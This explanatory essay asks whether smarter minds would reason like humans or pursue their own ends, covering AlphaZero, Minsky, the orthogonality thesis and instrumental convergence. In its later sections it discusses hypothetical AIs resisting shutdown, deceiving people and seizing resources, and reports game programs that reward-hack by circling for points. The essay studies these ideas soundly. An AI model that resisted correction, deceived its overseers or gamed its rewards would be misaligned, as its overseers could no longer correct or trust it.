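# Whether more intelligent minds would reason like humans or pursue their own ends

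## Two questions: how a mind reasons and what it wants

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how a mind much more intelligent than a human one would reason and what it would want. Nobody has a superintelligence (a mind far above the best human level in nearly every field) to examine, so they argue from thought experiments about aliens and machines, and from clever animals, gifted people, game-playing programs and, in the last few years, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

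AlphaZero played chess in ways that experts found strange, but it pursued the same result as a human player. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the program in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat a world-champion program in each. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder and a strong chess player, told a conference that it plays "in a third, almost alien, way", like neither a person nor an ordinary chess program. In his examples, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, it sacrificed a bishop and a queen for a better position, and in another case moved its queen into a corner of the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), who introduced the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scored each training game +1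 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and trained AlphaZero to get the highest score it could.

Saying that a program "wants" an outcome means only that its behaviour reliably tends towards that outcome, and adjusts when reaching it requires a different route. It need not imply that the program has feelings.

### Capability, style and ends

In this dispute, intelligence means the ability to solve hard and unfamiliar problems across many kinds of task. AlphaZero falls well short of that. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore evidence about a very capable specialist, and drawing conclusions about general intelligence from it requires a further inference.

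In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence somewhat differently, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He deliberately separates it from rationality, because some philosophers would not call a person with sufficiently perverse desires rational, however well that person plans. Including that requirement in the definition of intelligence would settle the question about ends before any cases were examined.

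Cognitive style is the way a mind reaches its answers: its concepts, shortcuts, subgoals and typical errors. Two equally capable minds can differ greatly in style, and whether a style counts as human-like depends on which part of it one compares. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that for each decision a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves, the AlphaZero program tens of thousands and a conventional chess engine tens of millions. On that measure the program falls between the person and the engine, and its makers called its selective search arguably more "human-like". Hassabis called it alien, but he was judging its moves. The two judgements don't conflict, but quoting only one would be misleading.

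A mind's ends are the things it wants. It wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because he enjoys the work. They look the same while they work, but the first would lose his reason to continue if someone gave him a table.

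The same test works in chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that the final goal of a chess plan is always the best obtainable result, while instrumental goals, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board, change with the position. Someone who watched only ordinary games might conclude that AlphaZero wanted pieces for their own sake. Its queen sacrifices rule this out, since a program with that goal would not give away its most valuable piece.

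Survival is the most important case. Humans mostly seem to value survival for its own sake. Bostrom argues that a machine that doesn't could still have reason to avoid destruction, because it can do more for its goal if it continues to exist. So if a machine resists being switched off, we can't tell from that alone what it ultimately wants.

### Four combinations

Taking style and ends together gives four kinds of mind, with plenty of intermediate cases.

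Gifted people are the obvious example of minds with human-like reasoning and human-like ends. Some machines might also qualify, such as a whole brain emulation, which is a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. Bostrom suggests that an emulation might keep that person's motives even after engineers had made it far more intelligent, but that the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt those motives.

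Human-like reasoning can also serve ends that hardly anyone shares. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he suffers like anybody else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom borrows the case, but his argument requires only that the man is not necessarily stupid, since he may be an excellent planner.

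AlphaZero is the nearest thing to a real example of unfamiliar reasoning used for a familiar end, though an imperfect one. A human player wants to win, but usually also wants prize money, a higher rating and an enjoyable afternoon, and AlphaZero has no counterpart to any of these.

The clearest examples of a mind foreign to us in both how it reasons and what it wants are imaginary. Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien in its makeup that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires. Human intuition would be of very little help in understanding a mind that combined the two.

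Language models are hard to classify by how they reason and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes three existing views of them: a rigid program that matches inputs to patterns in its training data, an alien creature with inscrutable goals, and something like a digital human. A rigid pattern-matcher would hardly have ends at all. The other two views are opposed on both questions.

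### Three meanings of "its own ends"

People who fear that an AI will pursue "its own ends" may mean ends unlike ours. The *Orthogonality* page describes alien birds who consider a nest correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, and who would still care about this if they became more intelligent. People may also mean ends that serve the mind itself, such as its survival, comfort or power, or they may mean final goals that the machine's makers did not intend.

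Whether a goal is strange, whether the developers intended it, and whether it serves the machine are separate questions. If engineers built a machine to count sand, its goal would be bizarre but intended, and would not benefit the machine. If a language model picked up a fear of death from the novels in its training data, that motive would be unintended and self-serving, but very human. If a model meant only to write software came to care about the suffering of insects, its goal would be unintended, but neither selfish nor especially odd.

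The phrase "own ends" is best kept for ends that a mind's maker did not intend, since "strange" already covers ends unlike ours and "selfish" covers ends that serve the mind itself. The phrase does not apply to a wild crow, because it had no maker, and we can ask only how closely the crow's ends resemble ours and whom they serve. It begins to apply to a laboratory mouse that somebody bred or engineered for a purpose.

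### How the machines learn

Self-play means training a program on games against itself instead of on human examples. AlphaZero started with a neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers) set at random, so it played at random. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves for each side. After the game, training adjusts the numbers to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the choices the search arrived at. The adjusted network then plays the next games, and the process repeats over millions of games. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, then among the strongest chess engines, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The psychologist Gary Marcus cautioned at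 the time that a great deal of human knowledge had gone into building the program.

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In this stage, called pretraining, developers have a neural network predict what comes next in a text, billions of times over, and adjust it when it is wrong. Good prediction requires more than knowing which words go together. Marks and colleagues observe that continuing the working of 347 × 28 requires the procedure for multiplication, and continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires some model of what each of them believes and wants. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that pretraining produces a base model, which only completes text and does not follow instructions.

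Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of requests with good responses. Then they have it produce its own responses and reinforce the ones people prefer, usually using a second network trained to predict those preferences. For mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that prove correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by independent experts, lists this method alongside training on human feedback.

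AlphaZero never saw a human game, so a human chess idea inside it cannot have been copied from one, whereas a human fear in a language model may well be a copy. It is also unsettled whether post-training leaves a language model with ends of its own. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as a character that the model has learned to play. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of that work, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. It adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like the characters they learned to imitate.

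### What people claim, and what would bear on it

Five positions recur in the debate. They do not all answer the same question, and several of them could be true at once.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that intelligent aliens would reason in ways we could recognise, because every problem-solver works under limits of space, time and materials. His claim is about how minds reason and leaves largely open what they want. He allowed that we might find no sympathy with the concerns of aliens who had evolved far beyond us. Evidence about his claim has to come from minds with histories separate from ours, such as octopuses or self-taught programs. Language models are poor evidence either way, because they learned from us. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be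 identified in the trained network, which gives Minsky some support. Concepts that people lack, or cannot learn when shown them, would count against him.

Another view is that a mind that reasons well enough will discover what is right and be moved to do it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) discusses moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, as one possible weak point in the theory that intelligence and goals vary separately. No experiment will settle whether such facts exist, but one could still look for whether capable minds of very different origin arrive at the same moral ends without being trained towards them. Answering ethics questions well would not be enough, since a mind can know what people call right without being moved to do it.

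The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Because the claim is about what is possible, a single clear case of a highly intelligent mind devoted to a pointless goal would support it strongly, while many examples of kind and highly intelligent minds would do little to weaken it. Refuting it would require showing that a mind could not keep certain goals as it became more intelligent. The thesis does not specify which goals a given training method will produce, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges.

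A fourth position addresses that gap by holding that a mind's ends depend on what shaped it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, contrasts animals, which natural selection shaped for survival, status and reproduction, with language models, which developers shape to imitate text, collect rewards on tasks and win users' approval. The best test would be to vary these pressures while holding ability roughly steady. Breeders do something like this with animals, and developers can do it by giving one base model different kinds of post-training. If the same ends appeared whatever the pressure, Karpathy's contrast would explain much less than it seems to.

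Finally, some people doubt that smarter minds will have a single consistent aim at all. Human motives are messy, another difficulty that Häggström examines, and greater intelligence might not make them more consistent. To find out, one would want to measure coherence, or how well a mind's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals, across many minds of differing ability. Coherence is hard to measure because mistakes can look like conflicting aims, as when a pupil who wants to get every sum right gets half of them wrong.

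## Minsky's aliens: whether every problem-solver would reason alike

In a 1985 essay, Minsky asked whether we could hold a conversation with intelligent aliens if we ever met them. He thought we could, provided they wanted to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. He believed speed sets intelligence apart. Evolution took a trillion bird-years to arrive at flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. He didn't count the inherited machinery an oriole uses to build its nest as intelligence, because it can't solve new kinds of problems.

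His case rests on two principles, which he called economics and sparseness.

### Economics

Space, time and materials are limited, so a mind's power depends on how well it manages them. Minsky concluded that any intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. The idea of an object helps it keep track of what fills space, and the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time.

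Minsky supported the claim about objects with a calculation. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible subsets of features, or about a quadrillion. A mind that treated every combination as a separate situation would never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. To learn, a mind has to group features into objects that stay the same while other things change. It needs the idea of causes for a similar reason. When many features interact, no mind can follow all the combinations, so it looks for the few features it can use to predict which actions will bring about a result.

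Minsky considered whether aliens might take in whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. He argued that this would have too great a drawback, because aliens who stored scenes whole could recognise a scene only if it were almost identical to an earlier one.

Minsky based his account of goals on the General Problem Solver, a theory that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. The solver replaces a difficult problem with easier ones and checks whether each step brings it closer to the goal. Minsky saw no way to prove that every alien must work like this, but he knew of no other idea as powerful. Subgoals come first in his list of seven ingredients he expected intelligent aliens to share with us.

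### Sparseness

Minsky's sparseness principle is that when two relatively simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. Minds develop by searching among possible ideas, and they try simple ones first, so separate minds should keep finding the same few ideas.

Minsky had tried something like this with his student Daniel Bobrow, using Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. They set out to list all such tables, starting with the smallest, and got through a few thousand. Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky called them A-machines. He judged that a machine that counted in a similar but not identical way would have to be so much more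 complicated that no brain was likely to think of it first.

The result is striking, but Minsky and Bobrow's experiment was small and used only one notation. Another way of writing programs might put different ones first. Adding one repeatedly is also much simpler than having ideas of cause and purpose, which Minsky only suspected were isolated in the same way. Researchers can now look for the same effect on a much larger scale by comparing the internal representations of separately trained neural networks.

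Minsky's other evidence came from trying to change arithmetic. At school he learned that minus times minus is plus, and wondered whether numbers could have a third sign. He spent days inventing multiplication tables, but each one either made one equal to two or had no signs.

Removing a number fails too. If there is no 4 and 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making the rest of arithmetic consistent again only gives the old numbers new names. Making two numbers equal produces a consistent system, but if 139 equals 145, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 is 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but nobody could keep track of real objects with one.

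In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, the cognitive scientist Louis Narens (1997) questioned whether aliens need arithmetic as we know it. He separated the ability to add, multiply and compare particular whole numbers from the general idea of a whole number. His example was a standard formal system for the real numbers, the continuous quantities on a number line. In it one can write 2 as 1 + 1 and 3 as 2 + 1, prove that 2 × 3 = 6, and do the same for any other whole numbers, but one cannot express "the set of all whole numbers". Aliens who thought this way could do engineering calculations and still not understand a message in prime numbers.

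This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology requires the idea of a whole number. It is a weaker objection to Minsky, who claimed that a search through simple processes would find counting early, because Narens did not show that his alternative is easy to find. Narens also proposed a universal idea of his own, the geometry of moving rigid objects, because anyone who builds equipment has to rearrange solid parts. He and Minsky both expected some ideas to be universal, but they disagreed about which ones.

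Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and said he would write as though things were clearer than they are. He wrote that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all sorts of ways. We also cannot tell by introspection which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us only because elaborate brain machinery controls it, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

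Minsky also thought the arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution. He hoped at most that aliens far beyond those stages would share some common ground with us in how they keep track of space and time. Superintelligences, the minds people most want to know about, might well be past the early stages too, so the arguments are least secure for them.

### Griffiths's three limitations

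Thomas Griffiths, who works on psychology and computer science at Princeton, also starts from limits but comes to a different conclusion about machines. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he asks which limits human minds work under and which parts of human thinking follow from them.

Humans have little time to learn. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. We therefore need strong built-in expectations that let us learn from a few cases. Our computation is also limited because each of us has one brain of fixed capacity, so we divide problems into parts and reuse old solutions. Finally, we cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, and Griffiths traces language, teaching and the gradual build-up of culture to that limit.

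Machines need not share any of these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to produce as much. Engineers can add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

His best example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown, with careful analysis and a great deal of computation, that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, with little structure that a person could learn. A 20-move solution need not pass through any stage that a person would recognise as progress. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through stages, such as completing one side.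 The human method takes more moves, but a short booklet can explain it.

### Whether intelligence needs subgoals

Minsky considers subgoals essential to intelligence, but Griffiths says that they are a consequence of limited computation, and that a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. He adds that Go experts found some machine play alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. This is weak evidence on its own, since a program might have a subgoal for which human players have no concept.

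Griffiths sets out the trade-off with a formula from rational metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner should decide what to think about. The reasoner should choose the computation *c* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected value of the best available action *a*, calculated from the probability that the computation gives each outcome *x* and the value *u* of that outcome. The second term measures the resources the computation uses. When thinking uses a lot of resources, a rough plan with subgoals can be the better choice, even if it leads to a slightly worse action. As the resources needed fall towards zero, any extra computation that improves the final choice becomes worth doing, and subgoals lose their advantage.

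Minsky's argument requires that thinking use some resources for every mind, which is true of any physical machine. Griffiths's argument requires that a mind's computing resources be small compared with the problem, so whether it applies depends on the problem. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, few enough for computers to handle with help from mathematicians. Designing a drug or proving a new theorem involves far more possibilities than any computer could check. Even a mind with a million times our computing power would have to limit its computation on such problems, though it might do so in different places. It could do in one step what we divide into fifty, or divide the task in ways we would not recognise.

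Minsky is probably right that a superintelligence would use subgoals on the hardest problems, but Griffiths is probably right that we should not expect them to be the ones humans use.

Minsky's remark about flight supports the same conclusion. Natural selection produced flight without plans, subgoals or any idea of cause, because it had a trillion bird-years to do it. Read the Sequences' *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on how badly people imagine aliens, gives natural selection as a real example of something that builds complex machines but does not work as we do. Minsky could exclude natural selection because he counted speed as part of intelligence. It is harder to exclude a computer for being slow if it can run through possibilities fast enough.

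Minsky and Griffiths have much less reason to disagree about biological aliens. Griffiths attributes the three limits largely to being a living organism, so an alien with one brain and one lifetime would be on the human side of his comparison. So would some machines, such as his example of a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

But the limits can't be the whole explanation. Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share them, yet mice have no written language and no method for solving a Rubik's cube.

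### Rescher's reply about questions

The astronomer Carl Sagan, among others, made a related argument that aliens will have much the same science as we do because they live under the same laws of nature. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objected in *Extraterrestrial Science*, his contribution to the same 1985 book as Minsky's, that science also depends on the inquirer, whose body, senses and society affect what it investigates. He thought we should presume that the science of remote aliens, like that of our own remote future, would be beyond us. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, Rescher (1987) argued that alien science would differ from ours in its formulation, its concepts and its choice of subject matter, even though it dealt with the same world.

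The last of these is the most interesting for Minsky's argument, because two correct sciences can answer different questions. *Xenology*, a survey of the study of extraterrestrial life, imagines Isaac Newton starting from geology instead of astronomy. The laws of heat and diffusion might then have come before those of motion and gravity.

The philosopher André Kukla went further, arguing that even aliens with concepts like ours would know only some of the truths about the world, and that these might not overlap at all with the ones we know. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post on Kukla's paper, objects that our physics covers every scale, so aliens would have to study something we study too. It adds that a science able to support technology must match the structure of the world somewhere. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) argues more narrowly that people searching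 for alien signals need only anticipate aliens who can build a radio or laser transmitter. These objections make a complete lack of overlap hard to believe, but Rescher's main point does not require one.

Even a real overlap might be hard to see. In *Beyond Experience*, Swartz (2001) recalls that physicists in the 1920s produced two versions of quantum mechanics, one using the mathematics of waves and the other using matrices, which are tables of numbers. He argues that a civilisation with only one kind of mathematics might not realise that a message in the other was mathematics at all. But physicists who knew both soon showed that the two versions were equivalent, which offers some hope that such an overlap could be recognised.

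Minsky could accept nearly all of this. He claimed that aliens would reason in terms of objects, causes and subgoals, and they could do so while investigating things that have never occurred to us. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, and a science is complicated.

### What the argument leaves open about ends

Under Minsky's principles, an intelligent mind will represent goals, but the principles do not determine which goals it will have. Breaking a task into subgoals works equally well for curing a disease or starting an epidemic. Minsky implicitly concedes that the principles leave goals open when he adds that the aliens must want to cooperate, since neither principle gives them a reason to.

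One item on Minsky's list, self-awareness, comes close to the question of ends, since he explained that it lets a problem-solver provide for its own welfare. But he did not argue that every intelligent mind must value its welfare for its own sake, rather than only as a means to something else.

Minsky restricted his argument to early stages of mental evolution, in which he said beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. He assumed that evolved creatures have these goals and did not derive them from intelligence, so a machine with a different history might lack them.

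Rescher's reply suggests that ends also affect reasoning, because what a creature cares about influences what it studies and which concepts it needs. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner ask whether technologically advanced aliens would want to understand the universe. If they didn't, they might reason about objects and causes as well as physicists do but have no physics to discuss with us.

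## The paperclip maximiser: whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Minsky's principles leave open which goals an intelligent mind can have. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about this question, in which a superintelligence's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has nothing against people and may fully understand why they object, but it turns them into paperclips along with everything else. It does so because their bodies contain atoms it could use and because they might try to stop it.

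Bostrom, who made the example famous, wanted to stop people assuming that other minds share human desires. He illustrates the mistake with a joke of Yudkowsky's about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find a woman attractive because men do. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find paperclips boring may be making the same mistake. Bostrom thinks a machine could want stranger things than any alien, because an alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury or its young.

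### Hume and the titanium cubes

The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system with too little intelligence, which may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid, which will soon lose its intelligence.

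The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, which lends support to the thesis. Someone who learns that the soup is poisoned will avoid it only if he wants to live. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every truth, including truths about what is good, and still not act on them unless it already had a suitable desire. Reasoning would show it how to get what it wanted, but its desires would have to come from something other than reasoning.

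Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

*If Anyone Builds It* offers a more constructive argument, which starts with a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. He works out the best ways to make cubes, and he doesn't stop because cubes are dull. A second mind does the same calculations but has no family, and the calculations control its actions directly, so it makes cubes without any further motive. This is better than pointing out that we can imagine a paperclip maximiser, since people can imagine impossible things. But it assumes that the skill can survive being separated from ordinary desires, which some opponents deny.

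### Possible, easy to build, or uncorrelated

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The first is that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. The second is that we could build one as easily as a superintelligence with any other goal. The third is that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the minds we actually build, so we could infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence.

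Bostrom's arguments support only the claim about possibility, and he warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. But he also says that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay for the effective altruism community, points out that this is a fairly strong claim about which goals artificial intelligence is likely to have. It was a natural guess in 2012, when many people imagined a programmer writing the goal down. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very worried about AI, now claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that the only preferences current training makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones.

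The confusion is common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll of readers on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. A differently worded question got 10 of 13 answers about what is theoretically possible. Both polls were tiny, and the paper suggests that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no logical connection".

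Even if intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated, we might still be able to predict an intelligent machine's goal. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the orthogonality thesis with chess computers, which differ in ability but all have the same goal. Their strength is uncorrelated with their goal, yet anyone can predict what the next one will aim at. Goals are hard to predict when the minds people build have widely differing goals, and how widely they differ depends on the builders and their methods.

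A warning about AI only has to show that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. If it could, its makers need to check its goals and can't assume that intelligence will make them good. A prediction that it *will* have terrible goals requires evidence about how people will build it and which goals that process tends to produce. The enormous number of possible goals can't replace that evidence. Nearly all possible arrangements of ten thousand bricks are heaps, but most of the arrangements that bricklayers make are walls, because bricklayers know how to build them. AI developers are less able to produce the goals they want.

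*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways intelligence and human-friendly goals might go together. Nearly all developers would prefer not to wipe out the world, so if friendly goals are not much harder to instil than others, most advanced AIs will have them. Or a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The essay takes no position on how likely any of this is.

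### How much Armstrong established

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, wrote the most detailed defence of the thesis. His paper *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) opens with famous scientists whose morals varied widely, but most of its arguments are about machines. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He sets these goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

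Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an agent of this kind trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for that goal has to believe that even this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. This makes the denial sound extreme, but it isn't a proof, because if such a superintelligent machine were impossible, everyone would fail to build it, however long they had.

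His best argument about machines we could build uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. Suppose the oracle were connected to a machine of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would ask which of its possible actions would lead to the most paperclips, and do whatever the oracle recommended. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would refuse to help or give false answers. Some opponents would say that, because they expect any superintelligence to care about what people do with its answers. But they have to explain why being able to predict the results of an action requires caring about them.

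Armstrong also asks why minds that fail to keep their makers' goals should all come to share the same morality, when accidents in design might just as easily leave them with widely different goals. He cites an online commenter who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for the AIs we could build, not to have proved it. He thinks its relevance to designers is "mainly limited to a warning". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises him for arguing mainly against people who think every superintelligence must end up with one of a few goals. The criticism is fair, because someone who expects only a strong tendency towards decent goals can accept nearly everything he says.

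### The case from moral facts

Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and are more strongly moved to do it. Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon describe this contrast, citing a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on machines that surpass human intelligence. If Kant was right, we might expect a superintelligence to be better than us morally as well as intellectually.

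The argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. A good enough reasoner can discover them.
3. Anyone who grasps that she ought to do something is moved to do it.

A superintelligence would then discover the moral facts, and knowing them would motivate it to act on them. It would stop making paperclips once it understood that there was no good reason to make so many.

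A paperclip maximiser could plausibly reason its way out of its goal. It would have to be excellent at mathematics, and if reasoning can discover facts about numbers and sets, which nobody can see or touch, perhaps it can discover moral facts too. The machine would also need a deep knowledge of human ethics, if only to deceive us, and it would be odd if it followed every argument to the end except the ones about its own goal. Preferring paperclips to happiness seems no easier to defend than the attitude of Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He can give no reason why the day of the week should matter, and many people feel that he would change if he thought about it for long enough.

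Imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine someone who refuses to believe in evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, and we don't expect greater intelligence to produce such people. The two cases differ, though, because the evidence counts against a person who rejects evolution, while a machine that wants paperclips need not be wrong about any observable fact.

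Philosophers take the premises seriously. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. So at most about 41% hold both, and Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

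Dung argues that even strong internalism does not make a superintelligence safe. An amoralist might be a professor who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but feels no inclination to avoid it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, since on their view a sincere moral judgement has to motivate. Likewise, they would say that a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting." Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

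A Kantian could answer that a machine without genuine moral judgement has missed an important truth, so it falls short of superintelligence. But Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality, so on his definition a machine that could not grasp moral facts might still be superintelligent. The two sides may then agree about how the machine would behave and disagree only about whether to call it fully rational. The machine's ability to plan is what matters to people worried about it, and the Kantian argument gives no reason to think that a machine without moral judgement would plan badly.

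A machine that followed the moral facts might not be good for us either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse the conclusion.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection. They summarise the usual argument for AI risk as having two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like ours, but more of it. In the second, the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow.

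Müller and Cannon's example is an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program. To be dangerous, it has to be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everybody. Yet it supposedly never thinks that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that can think about so much besides Go wouldn't think about these things too. An adult playing chess with a small child, by contrast, may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and lose on purpose.

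Dung replies that the machine could think all these thoughts without being motivated by them. It would judge any change to its final goal by its current goal, and a machine that stops wanting paperclips will usually make fewer of them. So it could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to replace it. Dung gives much the same answer to the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Even if they do, a machine could be able to recognise what is right without wanting to do it.

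Humans do revise their final goals, which is a problem for this reply. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That is hard to believe of hunger strikers, who refuse food for a cause. His better suggestion is that people and AI systems may differ, because in many AI systems something other than the system's own reasoning sets the goal. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and the system learns to get as much reward as it can. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game properly, and becoming very good at this gave them no reason to stop.

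But those programs operated in small worlds. Dung leaves open whether developers could train all the abilities of a superintelligence whatever reward they used, and whether his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways. This is a large gap because language models learn a great deal by predicting human text before developers train them with rewards.

Müller and Cannon are right that orthogonality is harder to establish for a mind that can reflect on its goals. But they don't show that reflection would make such a mind moral, and they accept that a machine with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do terrible damage.

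### Why a strange goal might lead to familiar behaviour

A mind that cared only about paperclips might still want many of the things that people want. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom took up the idea but disliked the word "drive", noting that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one helps almost everyone get what they want.

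In Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides survival, he lists keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A modest final goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. A machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to check the count. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but if using resources had no downside for the machine and it had no other goal, it would have no reason to stop.

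Bostrom gives several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. A latecomer might find that stronger rivals have already taken the resources. More brainpower isn't always worth having either. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain.

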